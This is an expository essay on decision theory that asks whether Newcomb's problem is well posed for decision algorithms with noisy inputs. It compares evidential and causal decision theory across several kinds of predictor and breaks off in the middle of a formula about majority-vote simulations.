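# Whether Newcomb's problem is well posed for decision algorithms with noisy inputs

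## Newcomb's problem and what "well posed" means

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome depends on facts it does not know. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may one-box (take only the opaque box) or two-box (take both). Before the agent chooses, a predictor with a good record has forecast the choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast, and nothing it does now can change what the opaque box holds.

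| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, according to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010). Benford had worked with Newcomb. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of the puzzle in 1969 and included a rule that many later versions omit: if the predictor expects the agent to let a random event decide, it leaves the opaque box empty.

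Some people doubted early on that the problem made sense. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner's March 1974 column in Scientific American, included Nozick's review of the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the puzzle. Of these readers, 89 would one-box, 37 would two-box and five proposed ways to cheat. The other 17 objected to the problem itself. Thirteen called its conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four held that no such predictor can exist because assuming one does leads to a contradiction.

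Those 17 readers were denying that the problem is well posed. A problem is well posed if its conditions can all hold together and they determine the payoff of every option the agent has. The same doubt now arises for decision algorithms, which are procedures that map an input to a choice, when part of the input is noise.

### The two calculations

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected payoff conditional on doing it. Suppose the prediction is right with probability R whichever act the agent chooses. An agent that one-boxes then finds the million with probability R:

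EDT value of one-boxing = R × $1,000,000

An agent that two-boxes finds the million only if the predictor made a mistake, and keeps the $1,000 in any case:

EDT value of two-boxing = (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) works through the case R = 0.9, where one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. In general, one-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two prizes. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) points out that R would have to exceed 0.55 if the opaque box could hold only ten times the visible sum.

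Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The act has no effect on what the opaque box already holds. Write q for the probability, whatever it may be, that the million is there:

CDT value of one-boxing = q × $1,000,000

CDT value of two-boxing = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of q. The comparison does not depend on R, so a CDT agent two-boxes however good the predictor is.

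The two theories differ over whether the probability of the million should change with the act. EDT sets it at R for one-boxing and 1 − R for two-boxing, because the act is evidence about the forecast, while CDT keeps it at q for both, because the act does not cause the forecast. Nozick defended the causal side with a medical example. A man does not know which of two men is his father, one of whom carried a gene that causes a fatal disease and also inclines people towards scholarship. Becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene, but giving up the academic career he prefers would not remove it. Nozick thought it absurd to give up the career on those grounds, and he saw no difference in Newcomb's problem that would justify one-boxing. The main argument for one-boxing is that people who one-box usually leave with a million and people who two-box usually do not.

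So far R has been a single number, but a predictor may be more accurate for one kind of chooser than the other. A careful statement of the problem therefore gives two conditional accuracies, the probability that the prediction is right given one-boxing (r₁) and the probability that it is right given two-boxing (r₂). Substituting these into the EDT calculation shows that one-boxing has the higher value when r₁ + r₂ > 1.001. For example, a predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everybody has r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0, which sum to 1. An agent that follows EDT should two-box against it, because the forecast is the same whatever the agent does, so the act is no evidence about the box's contents.

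### A program in place of the person

Most of the literature assumes a human chooser, and Neal lists this first among his conditions for the standard problem. Many of the readers who called the conditions inconsistent argued that a predictable choice cannot be free. A program is an easier case in this respect, because it can be predicted without settling that question. Cavalcanti (2009) remarks in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* that running another copy of the program with the same inputs is enough.

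Noise makes it hard to give a copy of the program "the same inputs". The program's choice can be written as f(s, n), where f is the decision algorithm, s is the situation and n is input noise. The situation covers the facts the agent is meant to respond to, such as the boxes, the prizes and the predictor's rule. The noise is variation in the algorithm's input that those facts do not determine. If n arises after the prediction, a predictor that has f and s can still run a copy of the program, but it has to make up a value for n, which may differ from the one the program later receives.

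For example, a robot's program might one-box if its light sensor reads 100 or less and two-box otherwise. The true brightness of the room is 98, which the predictor knows and which counts as part of s. When the sensor takes its reading, electrical flicker adds a whole number from −4 to +5, each equally likely. The robot therefore one-boxes if the flicker is +2 or less, which covers seven of the ten values, and two-boxes on the other three. A predictor with perfect knowledge of the program and the room would know that the robot one-boxes with probability 0.7, but not which choice it will make this time.

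In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) describe a similar situation, except that the variation comes from the program's own random choice rather than its input. They note that in most versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts the act with some fixed accuracy and the agent cannot make random choices that the predictor fails to foresee. They think a different version fits AI better, because a program can act at least pseudo-randomly, while anyone who knows its source code can predict the probabilities of its choices.

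Noise is a problem because an agent like the robot may not have a single R, equal for both choices, to put into the EDT calculation. If noise only lowered R, it would matter little. A fall from 0.99 to 0.7 leaves R far above 0.5005, so EDT and CDT would still disagree. Nozick thought that everyone would two-box if R were as low as 0.6, but Neal doubts this, and the EDT calculation doesn't support it.

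### Three ways a restatement can fail

Restating Newcomb's problem for a chooser of the form f(s, n) can produce conditions that contradict each other, leave a payoff unspecified, or consistently fix every payoff but make EDT and CDT agree. A contradiction or an unspecified payoff makes the problem ill posed. In the third case the problem is still well posed, but it lacks the disagreement between EDT and CDT for which philosophers study it.

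Wolpert and Benford worked out the algebra of the contradiction for the ordinary problem with a human chooser. They imagine two reasoners. Fearful takes the predictor's conditional accuracy as given and decides only how likely he is to one-box. Realist takes the probability of each forecast as given and assumes that he can choose independently of it. These assumptions conflict if the prediction is right with probability α > 1/2 for either choice. Independence requires the predictor to forecast one-boxing equally often for agents who one-box and agents who two-box, but those rates are α and 1 − α respectively, which are equal only if α = 1/2. The one exception is an agent certain to make a particular choice, because then there is no rate for the other choice to compare.

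*What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009), the longer version of their paper, calls a game "over-played" if the players' strategies cannot all hold at once, and "under-played" if the strategies leave more than one probability distribution possible. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question is not properly posed until someone specifies whether Fearful or Realist has described the game correctly.

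Neal replies that Realist's assumption discards the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem. CDT does not need that assumption, because it requires only that the choice has no causal effect on the forecast, and the two can still be correlated. This seems a good answer for the ordinary problem, but it does not apply to the robot. Once the program and the room are fixed, the robot's choice varies only with the flicker, which arises after the prediction from a source the predictor cannot consult. The set-up then makes the choice independent of the forecast, so this independence cannot be rejected as a bad interpretation. Adding the condition that the predictor is right 99% of the time about this robot, whichever way it chooses, makes the problem contradictory.

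The payoffs are left open when the predictor is described loosely. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that a "highly accurate" predictor might only be right in most cases overall, which leaves the solution indeterminate. If 99 people in 100 one-box and the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone, it is right 99% of the time, yet r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0, and the EDT values are $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,001,000 for two-boxing. A predictor with r₁ = r₂ = 0.99 is also right 99% of the time, but the values are then $990,000 and $11,000. Schmidtz and Wright mention a related gap, also from Levi. Even if 90% of the people predicted to one-box do so, the predictor may not have correctly predicted the choice of 90% of those who one-box. Neal closes both gaps by stating the conditional accuracies outright, which takes one sentence.

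When the chooser is noisy, it is also unclear what is in the box. The robot one-boxes seven times in ten. If the predictor acts on the robot's more likely choice, it puts the million in the box. If Nozick's rule about random events covers sensor flicker, the predictor leaves the box empty. Nozick had in mind people who toss a coin on purpose, so neither his wording nor the phrase "reliable predictor" settles what the box contains.

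Suppose we settle this by stipulating that the predictor always acts on the likelier choice. The conditions are now consistent and every payoff is fixed. But the million is in the box on every run, so the robot gets $1,000,000 if it one-boxes and $1,001,000 if it two-boxes. EDT and CDT both favour two-boxing. This is a good decision problem, but it is useless as a test of the two theories. Philosophers use Newcomb's problem to set EDT against CDT. If one-boxing is rational, that counts against CDT, and if two-boxing is rational, that counts against EDT. When both theories favour the same act, no judgement about the act can count for one theory and against the other. Neal reports that other writers, José Luis Bermúdez and Arif Ahmed, also treat the conflict as essential. Anyone who removes a contradiction by changing the predictor therefore has to check that EDT and CDT still disagree.

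### Two conditions on accuracy

Whether they still disagree depends on whose probabilities the accuracy figure describes. Neal separates two conditions, and the standard problem has to meet both.

One concerns accuracy as an outside observer measures it. Among agents who one-box the predictor is right with probability R, and among agents who two-box it is right with the same probability R. An observer could estimate both figures from the record of past episodes. With Prₒ for the observer's probabilities:

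Prₒ(correct | one-box) = Prₒ(correct | two-box) = R

The other concerns accuracy by the agent's own lights. Let B stand for everything the agent knows that might bear on how predictable it is. B includes the set-up, the value of R, anything the agent knows about the predictor's method, its own history and the progress of its deliberation so far. With Prₛ for the agent's subjective probabilities:

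Prₛ(correct | one-box and B) = Prₛ(correct | two-box and B) = R

In other words, whichever act the agent considers, nothing it knows about itself should lead it to expect the predictor to do better or worse than R in its own case. Neal's examples of such knowledge include living in Paris, having a headache and feeling an initial pull towards one box. For scenarios that someone could stage, he allows the probabilities in both conditions to differ slightly from R.

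Under EDT, an agent calculates the expected payoff of an act from its own beliefs, conditional on the act and everything else it knows. The earlier calculation with R is valid only because the condition placed on the agent's beliefs allows the observer's R to be used in place of them.

Neal uses agents who randomise to show that the observer's condition can hold when the agent's does not. Half of them one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly, and it forecasts one-boxing for the 0.8 group and two-boxing for the 0.2 group. Of every 100 agents, 50 one-box on average, and 40 of those 50 belong to the 0.8 group, so the predictor is right about 80% of the agents who one-box and, by the same count, 80% of those who two-box. The observer's condition therefore holds with R = 0.8. But an agent who knows that she has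 settled on 0.8 can infer that the predictor forecast one-boxing. For her, the forecast is certain to be right if she one-boxes and wrong if she two-boxes, so her conditional accuracies are 1 and 0, and EDT favours two-boxing just as CDT does. Before her randomising device gives its result, she can still say that the forecast has an 80% chance of being right, and Neal considers a weaker condition that requires only this. However, EDT uses the conditional accuracies to compare the two acts. The light-sensing robot is in the same position as this agent if it knows its own program and the brightness of the room.

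Self-knowledge can have the same effect without any randomness. Neal discusses a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle predicts contestants' choices with 99% accuracy. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and the oracle asked her only whether she is one. If she knows that nearly all such students two-box, she can infer that the opaque box is empty before she decides. She then essentially faces the transparent Newcomb problem, in which the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. The oracle is still 99% accurate across contestants, but that figure no longer gives the student her own conditional probabilities. Neal argues that other predictors, which also rely on ordinary statistics about groups of people, could meet both conditions.

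A very high R makes the condition on the agent's beliefs easier to accept. Someone who faces a predictor with 90% accuracy may suspect that she is among the 10% of people it gets wrong. With 99.99% accuracy, this is much harder to believe. R may not be able to get that high when the agent is a noisy program. No forecast of a single act by the robot can be right more than 70% of the time, however much the predictor knows about the program and the room.

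*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) analyses a generalised Newcomb problem in which the predictor has all the agent's data and perhaps more. If the agent does not believe that the predictor knows more than she does about her own decision system, two-boxing is the only choice that meets the paper's standard of optimality. A person can usually suppose that a skilled predictor knows something about her that she does not, but a program with access to its own source code and to a description of its situation may have no grounds to suppose this.

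## What an accurate prediction means when the agent's input is noisy

Suppose the light-sensing robot stands in a slightly darker room, with a true brightness of 96 instead of 98. Its program still one-boxes if the sensor reads 100 or less, so it now one-boxes on nine of the ten possible flicker values and two-boxes only when the flicker is +5.

An engineer could build two predictors for this robot that are each right 90% of the time. The blind predictor has information about the program and the room but not the flicker, and it forecasts one-boxing on every run. For the peeking predictor, the engineer makes the sensor take its reading early and store it, and the predictor reads the stored value before it fills the opaque box. The peeking predictor would be right every time, except that a fault reverses one forecast in ten at random.

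EDT recommends two-boxing against the blind predictor and one-boxing against the peeking predictor. With the blind predictor, the opaque box always holds the million, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. With the peeking predictor, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. The program, the room, the prizes and the 90% accuracy are the same in both cases. Describing the predictor only as "right 90% of the time" therefore leaves the expected payoffs open, which makes the problem ill posed by the definition used here. This objection doesn't rely on doubts about free will or about whether such a predictor could exist, since both predictors are easy to build.

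### How much the choice reveals about the forecast

The two predictors differ in how far the forecast varies with the choice. Let D be the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing given that the agent one-boxes, minus the same probability given that the agent two-boxes:

D = Pr(forecast one-boxing | one-box) − Pr(forecast one-boxing | two-box)

The first term is the conditional accuracy r₁. The second is 1 − r₂, because a forecast of one-boxing is a mistake when the agent two-boxes. So D = r₁ + r₂ − 1. D is 0 for the blind predictor, which has r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0, and 0.8 for the peeking predictor, which has r₁ = r₂ = 0.9.

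EDT's condition for one-boxing, r₁ + r₂ > 1.001, therefore becomes D > 0.001. The EDT value of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by $1,000,000 × D − $1,000. With other prizes, the threshold for D is the visible sum divided by the large prize.

A threshold of 0.001 is very low. David Lewis's *Prisoners Dilemma* (1979) makes a similar point, calling the predictor's extreme reliability inessential to the dispute and noting that even a poor replica of an agent may have significant predictive power. But the threshold applies to D, and a predictor can have high overall accuracy even when D is zero.

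One experiment gave its subjects enough information to work out D. In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted whether they would take one box or two, with 20 points in the visible box and possibly 250 in the other. They also told them that 92% of earlier participants who took one box had found the 250 points, against 17% of those who took both. Those figures give a D of 0.75, and the threshold for those prizes is 20/250, or 0.08. About two-thirds of the subjects took one box. Neal points out that no such program existed. He also reports that a simple rule, applied afterwards to the subjects' earlier answers, would have been right about 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. That rule has a D of 0.41, which is probably too high because the rule was chosen and tested on data from the same 40 people.

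### Known program, independent noise

The blind predictor's D of zero isn't a peculiarity of forecasting the same thing every time. It follows from two conditions, whatever method the predictor uses:

- The agent knows its program f and its situation s.
- The noise n is independent of everything the predictor uses, which may include f, s, past records and random devices of its own.

With f and s known, the choice f(s, n) can vary only with n. The forecast varies only with what the predictor uses. Since these are independent, so are the choice and the forecast. Write p for the probability that the program one-boxes and g for the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing, and suppose that p is neither 0 nor 1. Independence means that the two happen together with probability g × p, so:

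Pr(forecast one-boxing | one-box) = (g × p) / p = g

Pr(forecast one-boxing | two-box) = (g × (1 − p)) / (1 − p) = g

D is g − g, which is zero. The conditional accuracies, r₁ = g and r₂ = 1 − g, sum to 1, so a predictor of this kind can improve its accuracy for one choice only by losing the same amount for the other.

Overall accuracy can still be very high. It is the average of the two conditional accuracies, weighted by how often the program makes each choice:

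Overall accuracy = p × g + (1 − p) × (1 − g)

If p is above one half, the overall accuracy is largest when g = 1, where it equals p. A blind predictor can therefore be right 99.9% of the time about a program that one-boxes on 999 runs in 1,000. D is still zero, and EDT still favours two-boxing by $1,000. Rarer noise raises the overall accuracy but does not change D, as long as some noise remains. If p is exactly 1, there are no two-boxing runs, so the probability of a forecast given two-boxing is undefined.

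Running a copy of the program doesn't help either. Suppose a copying predictor runs the robot's program once with a made-up flicker value and predicts whatever the copy does. The copy one-boxes nine times in ten, so g = 0.9, r₁ = 0.9 and r₂ = 0.1. The copying predictor is right 82% of the time, which is worse than the blind predictor. This is because the copy matches the robot in everything except the flicker, and once the program and the room are known, only the flicker determines the choice.

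Neal derives the same sum for human participants. He considers a predictor that sorts people into categories and forecasts one-boxing for each category with a set probability. A participant who knows her category and its probability, say 0.7, should conclude that the forecast is right with probability 0.7 if she one-boxes and 0.3 if she two-boxes. Neal thinks this is no longer a Newcomb problem, because she knows too much. Without that knowledge, she could learn something from her own choice about people in her category, and so about what the predictor probably forecast for them. The robot can't learn this way even if it doesn't know how the predictor works, because it already knows its program and can learn only about the flicker from its choice.

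### Seeing a little of the noise

The result fails if the predictor has any information about the noise, and very little information is enough to change what EDT recommends. Suppose the predictor sees the stored sensor reading on a fraction L of runs and forecasts correctly on those. It forecasts one-boxing on all other runs. The runs on which it sees the reading are selected independently of the flicker.

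If the robot one-boxes, this predictor has certainly forecast one-boxing, whether or not it saw the reading. If the robot two-boxes, the predictor has forecast one-boxing only if it did not see the reading, which has probability 1 − L. So:

D = 1 − (1 − L) = L

The same holds if the predictor instead forecasts one-boxing with a fixed probability g on the runs where it doesn't see the noise. The probability of that forecast is then L + (1 − L) × g given one-boxing and (1 − L) × g given two-boxing, so the difference is again L. With the standard prizes, EDT therefore favours one-boxing when the predictor sees the noise on more than one run in 1,000.

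The table compares the four predictors of the robot in the darker room. The leaky one sees two readings in 1,000.

| Predictor | Overall accuracy | r₁ | r₂ | D | EDT value of one-boxing | EDT value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Copying | 82% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Leaky | 90.02% | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | $1,000,000 | $999,000 |
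| Peeking | 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | $900,000 | $101,000 |

The blind and leaky predictors have almost the same overall accuracy. Over 10,000 runs, the blind predictor is right about 9,000 times and the leaky one about 9,002 times. Chance typically moves either total by about 30, so counting correct predictions can't tell them apart. The runs on which the robot two-boxes are much more informative, because the blind predictor gets none of them right and the leaky one gets about two in every 1,000.

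A description of a noisy agent must therefore specify where the noise comes from. If the flicker depends slightly on the temperature of the room, and the predictor has a thermometer, the flicker and the prediction are no longer independent. Whether D then exceeds 0.001 depends on the electronics and can't be determined from an overall accuracy of 90%. A smaller prize in the opaque box would make EDT's recommendation less sensitive to such slight dependence. If the box held at most $10,000, for example, EDT would favour one-boxing only if the predictor saw the noise on more than one run in ten.

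### What an observer measures and what the agent knows

So far the agent has known its own program. An outside observer who studies many agents usually doesn't know each one's program, and may measure a large D where every agent finds none. Neal's example of the two groups of randomising agents shows how. With 50 agents in each group, the expected numbers are:

| Group | Forecast for everyone in the group | One-box | Two-box |
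|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes with probability 0.8 | One-boxing | 40 | 10 |
| One-boxes with probability 0.2 | Two-boxing | 10 | 40 |

The observer's accuracy is 80% for each choice when calculated by column, so D is 0.6. Agents who one-boxed left with $800,000 on average, and those who two-boxed left with $201,000.

An agent who knows her group should instead use only her own group's row. In that row, one choice always matches the forecast and the other never does, and D is zero. Two-boxing pays $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 in the 0.8 group, and $1,000 rather than nothing in the 0.2 group.

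The observer's D of 0.6 comes entirely from not knowing which group each agent belongs to. Before an agent chooses, the observer gives her a 50% chance of being in the 0.8 group. This rises to 80% if she one-boxes and falls to 20% if she two-boxes. The difference is D, because the predictor forecasts one-boxing for exactly the agents in the 0.8 group. An agent who already knows her group learns nothing about it from her choice. This weakens the argument that one-boxing must be rational because people who one-box usually end up richer. In this example, one-boxers are richer on average because more of them belong to the group for which the predictor filled the box, but within each group two-boxers do better by $1,000.

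Neal's weaker condition asks only how likely the forecast is to be right by the agent's own lights, without fixing the act:

Prₛ(correct | B) = R

Prₛ again stands for the agent's own probabilities and B for everything she knows, including any decision to randomise. Before an agent uses her randomising device, the probability of a correct forecast is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 if she is in the 0.8 group and 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 if she is in the 0.2 group. The weaker condition therefore holds for every agent in the example, even though D is zero for all of them.

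This makes the weaker condition a poor substitute for making EDT and CDT disagree. An agent that one-boxes with probability 0.8 can meet it with conditional accuracies of 1 and 0, or with 0.8 and 0.8, and EDT gives different advice in the two cases. Whether the condition holds also depends as much on the agent as on the predictor. If an agent in the 0.8 group changed her mind after the forecast and one-boxed with probability 0.6, the forecast's chance of being right would fall to 60%, though the predictor had done nothing differently. Neal says the weaker condition is easier to satisfy, and he keeps it for scenarios in which the agent's randomising is unpredictable. Such an agent can still use it to know how often to expect a correct forecast.

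In a footnote he mentions that observers who can see how an agent randomises could instead count a forecast as correct if it names the act the agent was more likely to choose. By that standard the predictor in the example is right 100% of the time. This is a reasonable measure of how well the predictor knows the agents' programs, but D remains zero within each group. Even if a predictor knows everything about an agent's tendencies, its forecast can be unconnected to the act the agent performs.

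### Overall accuracy and how often agents one-box

According to Neal, Levi objected that a "highly accurate" predictor may be accurate only overall. A later collection reprinted Levi's article as *Newcomb's many problems* (Levi, 1978).

The formula for overall accuracy shows when 90% accuracy leaves D ambiguous. If agents one-box exactly half the time, overall accuracy is the average of r₁ and r₂, and D is twice the overall accuracy minus 1, so D must be 0.8. If agents one-box nine times in ten, as the robot does, D can be anywhere from 0 to about 0.89.

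Neal quotes Robert Stalnaker's recollection of first hearing the problem. Stalnaker thought it obvious that one should take both boxes. A predictor that was right 90% of the time didn't puzzle him, because he assumed that almost everyone would two-box and the predictor could safely forecast two-boxing for all of them. He later admitted that he was wrong about what people choose. If he had been right, the forecast would have been the same for everybody, with r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1, and EDT would also have recommended taking both boxes.

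Neal's reply, to state the two conditional accuracies and require them to be equal, works for a human population. One of his own numerical examples shows how badly overall accuracy can mislead. Imagine that 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% to a category in which 55% do. Altogether 15% of people one-box. There are at least three ways to predict their choices:

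| Method of prediction | Overall accuracy | r₁ | r₂ | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast two-boxing for everyone | 85% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Forecast the commoner choice in each category | 87% | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Adjust the forecasts until r₁ and r₂ are equal | 77% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The predictor equalises the accuracies by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of people in the larger one. Neal calculates that 77% is the highest equal accuracy these categories allow. This is the only one of the three methods that meets his standard requirement as an observer would measure it. It also has the lowest overall accuracy, eight percentage points below a method that uses no information about the individual.

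The reply does not work for a noisy program that knows itself. If its noise is independent of what the predictor uses, the conditional accuracies must sum to 1, so they cannot both be 0.9. They can be equal only at 0.5, where EDT favours two-boxing. Neal's extra sentence removes an ambiguity when the chooser is drawn from a population, but here it introduces a contradiction. He lets the probabilities differ slightly from R in realistic scenarios, but the gap here is far too large for that to help.

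One could keep the requirement by dropping the assumption that the noise is independent. If the predictor sees the stored reading on 80% of runs and tosses a fair coin on the rest, both conditional accuracies are 0.9. The stated accuracies would then be consistent, but they would require a predictor with substantial access to the noise, and a reader who imagined a predictor studying only the program would have misunderstood the case.

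Neal could answer that his conditions allow for exceptions, since he accepts that a Newcomb problem may be valid even if a few unusual participants don't meet them. He also thinks that most discussions can ignore the rare person who chooses at random, because the usual arguments give nobody a reason to do so. That reason doesn't apply to a program with a noisy sensor, because the noise affects its choice whether or not randomising would be sensible. Neal also says that a problem is not valid if the conditions fail for participants who follow one of the decision procedures under test. This rule seems to exclude the version of the problem in which the procedure under test is a program with noisy input.

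### Whether there are two games

Wolpert and Benford instead attribute the ambiguity to Fearful and Realist playing two different games, in which the agent and the predictor each set some of the probabilities.

In Fearful's game, the predictor sets the two conditional accuracies, and the agent does best against a perfect predictor by one-boxing with probability 1. The predictor in Realist's game sets only the probability of forecasting one-boxing, and the agent does best by two-boxing with probability 1.

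In the longer version of their paper, they ask whether the two games could be merged. If both players have all the strategies from both games, no set of probabilities can satisfy some combinations of those strategies. The same problem arises if the agent has Realist's freedom and the predictor has Fearful's. For example, an agent that two-boxes three times in four whatever the forecast cannot be paired with a perfect predictor. Taking the agent's part from Fearful's game and the predictor's from Realist's is consistent, but the result is just Realist's game.

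They add that the argument does not depend on when the prediction takes place. The predictor could act after the choice and even watch it happen. In that version, Fearful worries that the predictor can see what he does, and Realist assumes that he can hide it completely. It helps to think about the robot in the same way. Its choice is hidden if it depends on flicker that the predictor cannot see, but not if it depends on a stored reading that the predictor can inspect.

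The sum-to-one result shows that the games are more closely related than Wolpert and Benford suggest. In Fearful's game, the predictor can set conditional accuracies that sum to 1. The forecast is then independent of the choice, and the probabilities are those of Realist's game. Realist's game is therefore the case in which D is zero. The games contradict each other when D is not zero and both choices are possible. In their proof, Wolpert and Benford assume that both accuracies equal some α above one half, so D equals 2α − 1, which is positive. If the problem states r₁ and r₂, we therefore don't need to ask which game the agent is playing.

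They also call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant, since the contradiction arises for every α above one half. They are right about the contradiction, but accuracy still affects which choice is better. With α = 0.5003, Fearful expects $500,300 from one-boxing and $500,700 from two-boxing. The two games are still incompatible, but both favour two-boxing.

Neal is right that CDT can recommend two-boxing without Realist's assumption, which weakens Wolpert and Benford's claim that picking a game settles whether to one-box or two-box. Against the peeking predictor, D is 0.8, so the game is clearly Fearful's, but EDT favours one-boxing there and CDT still favours two-boxing. Wolpert and Benford can get a single answer only by assuming that the agent should maximise expected payoff conditional on the act, which defenders of CDT deny.

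His objection that Realist ignores the predictor's skill is less convincing when the chooser is a noisy program. The blind predictor is skilled in the ordinary sense, since it knows the program and the room perfectly, and no predictor without access to the flicker could be right more often. Its D is zero because nothing that could still vary affects both the forecast and the choice. In the human case, the two have a common cause, such as the person's character or habits of reasoning, and because the person is uncertain about it, the choice can be evidence about the forecast. The robot's program and the brightness of the room are also common causes, but the robot knows both, so its choice gives it no evidence about the forecast.

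Neal uses the same reasoning in his analysis of prediction by category. He treats the forecast and the choice as independent given a participant's category, because neither influences the other and the predictor randomises separately. The correlation he needs comes from the participant not knowing certain things, such as her own category.

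## How the predictor treats an agent that could go either way

A predictor that cannot see the robot's flicker can still know p, the probability that the robot one-boxes. In the darker room, p is 0.9. Apart from Nozick's clause about random events, the original problem has no rule for turning p into a decision about the box, so someone has to add one.

As before, g is the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing, which is also the probability that the opaque box holds the million. The agent takes the opaque box whichever act it performs, so it gets the million with probability g. It gets the visible $1,000 only if it two-boxes. Therefore:

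Expected payoff = $1,000,000 × g + $1,000 × (1 − p)

The table applies this formula to four possible rules. The last column gives the payoff of the robot in the darker room.

| What the predictor does | Best p | Payoff at the best p | Payoff at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills the box with probability p | 1 | $1,000,000 | $900,100 |
| Fills the box if p is at least 1/2 | 1/2 | $1,000,500 | $1,000,100 |
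| Runs three independent simulations and follows the majority | 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 | $972,100 |
| Leaves the box empty if noise can affect the choice at all | As near 0 as possible | Just under $1,000 | $100 |

The formula compares values of p, as an engineer might before the predictor examines the program, whereas EDT compares the two acts. None of these predictors has information about the noise on the actual run. So for an agent that knows its own p and could still perform either act, r₁ and r₂ sum to 1, and EDT favours two-boxing under all four rules.

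### Filling the box in proportion to p

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, a post on his blog, considers someone who hopes to escape the dilemma by tossing a coin. His predictor works out the probability p that the person will one-box, then puts the million in the box with that same probability. The forecast and the choice are independent, so the expected payoff is:

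$1,000,000 × p² + $1,001,000 × p(1 − p) + $1,000 × (1 − p)²

The three terms cover a one-boxer whom the predictor expected to one-box, a two-boxer whom it expected to one-box, and a two-boxer whom it expected to two-box. A one-boxer whom it expected to two-box gets nothing, so that case adds no term. The sum simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p). Raising p by 0.01 always adds $9,990, so the best p is 1.

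A predictor can follow this rule without calculating p. The copying predictor forecasts whatever a single copy of the program does, so g = p.

When a reader objected that no predictor could foresee a coin toss with complete accuracy, Aaronson replied that the predictor only needs to know the probabilities. They determine the payoffs, but only because he has stipulated how the predictor uses them. His rule also makes the predictor less accurate. Neal points out that if p is 1/2, the forecast is right only half the time.

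Neal adds that the proportional rule preserves the conflict between EDT and CDT in Newcomb's problem if the agent chooses p directly. EDT recommends p = 1, because choosing a high p is evidence that the predictor expected a high p. CDT recommends p = 0, because the box is already full or empty and a lower p only raises the chance of getting the extra $1,000.

The rule does not require a perfect predictor either. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, treat Newcomb's problem as an environment that responds to a learning agent's policy rather than merely to the act it performs. Suppose such a predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability p, but a fault then reverses the forecast with probability 1 − α. This gives:

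g = α × p + (1 − α) × (1 − p)

A higher p now raises the expected payoff when 1,000,000 × (2α − 1) > 1,000, that is, when α > 0.5005. In the ordinary problem, one-boxing is rational under EDT when R exceeds the same threshold.

### Filling the box above a threshold

A predictor could instead act on the agent's more likely choice, filling the opaque box whenever the probability p of one-boxing is at least 1/2. An agent that meets this condition is certain to get the $1,000,000, and also gets the visible $1,000 whenever it two-boxes. Its expected payoff is $1,000,000 + $1,000 × (1 − p), which falls as p rises. The agent therefore does best at p = 1/2, where it expects $1,000,500. An agent with p = 0.499 finds the opaque box empty and expects only $501.

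If p has to be more than 1/2, no value of p is best. An agent with p = 0.51 expects $1,000,490 and one with p = 0.501 expects $1,000,499, and whatever value an agent picks, another lies closer to 1/2 and pays more. The problem is still well posed as defined here, because the rule fixes the payoff for every p. The missing optimum hardly matters in practice, since an agent with p = 0.500001 expects only a tenth of a cent less than the limit of $1,000,500. The robot's flicker has ten equally likely values, so its p can only be a whole number of tenths, and the best available value is 0.6, worth $1,000,400.

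The tie at 1/2 matters much more, and requiring the predictor to be accurate doesn't determine what it will predict there. By Neal's standard of naming the likelier choice, either forecast counts as correct for an agent with p at exactly 1/2. A predictor that is always correct by this standard could therefore fill the box, giving the agent an expected $1,000,500, or leave it empty, giving an expected $500.

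### Following the majority of several simulations

Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a person perfectly. Quantum physics rules out copying a physical state without disturbing it, and a person's decision may depend on details too fine to measure. He suggests that a predictor might therefore run several simulations, each with different random events, and predict the majority choice.

He works out the case of three simulations in which the real participant and every simulated one deliberately randomise, one-boxing with probability p. At least two of the three simulations one-box with probability:

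g = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

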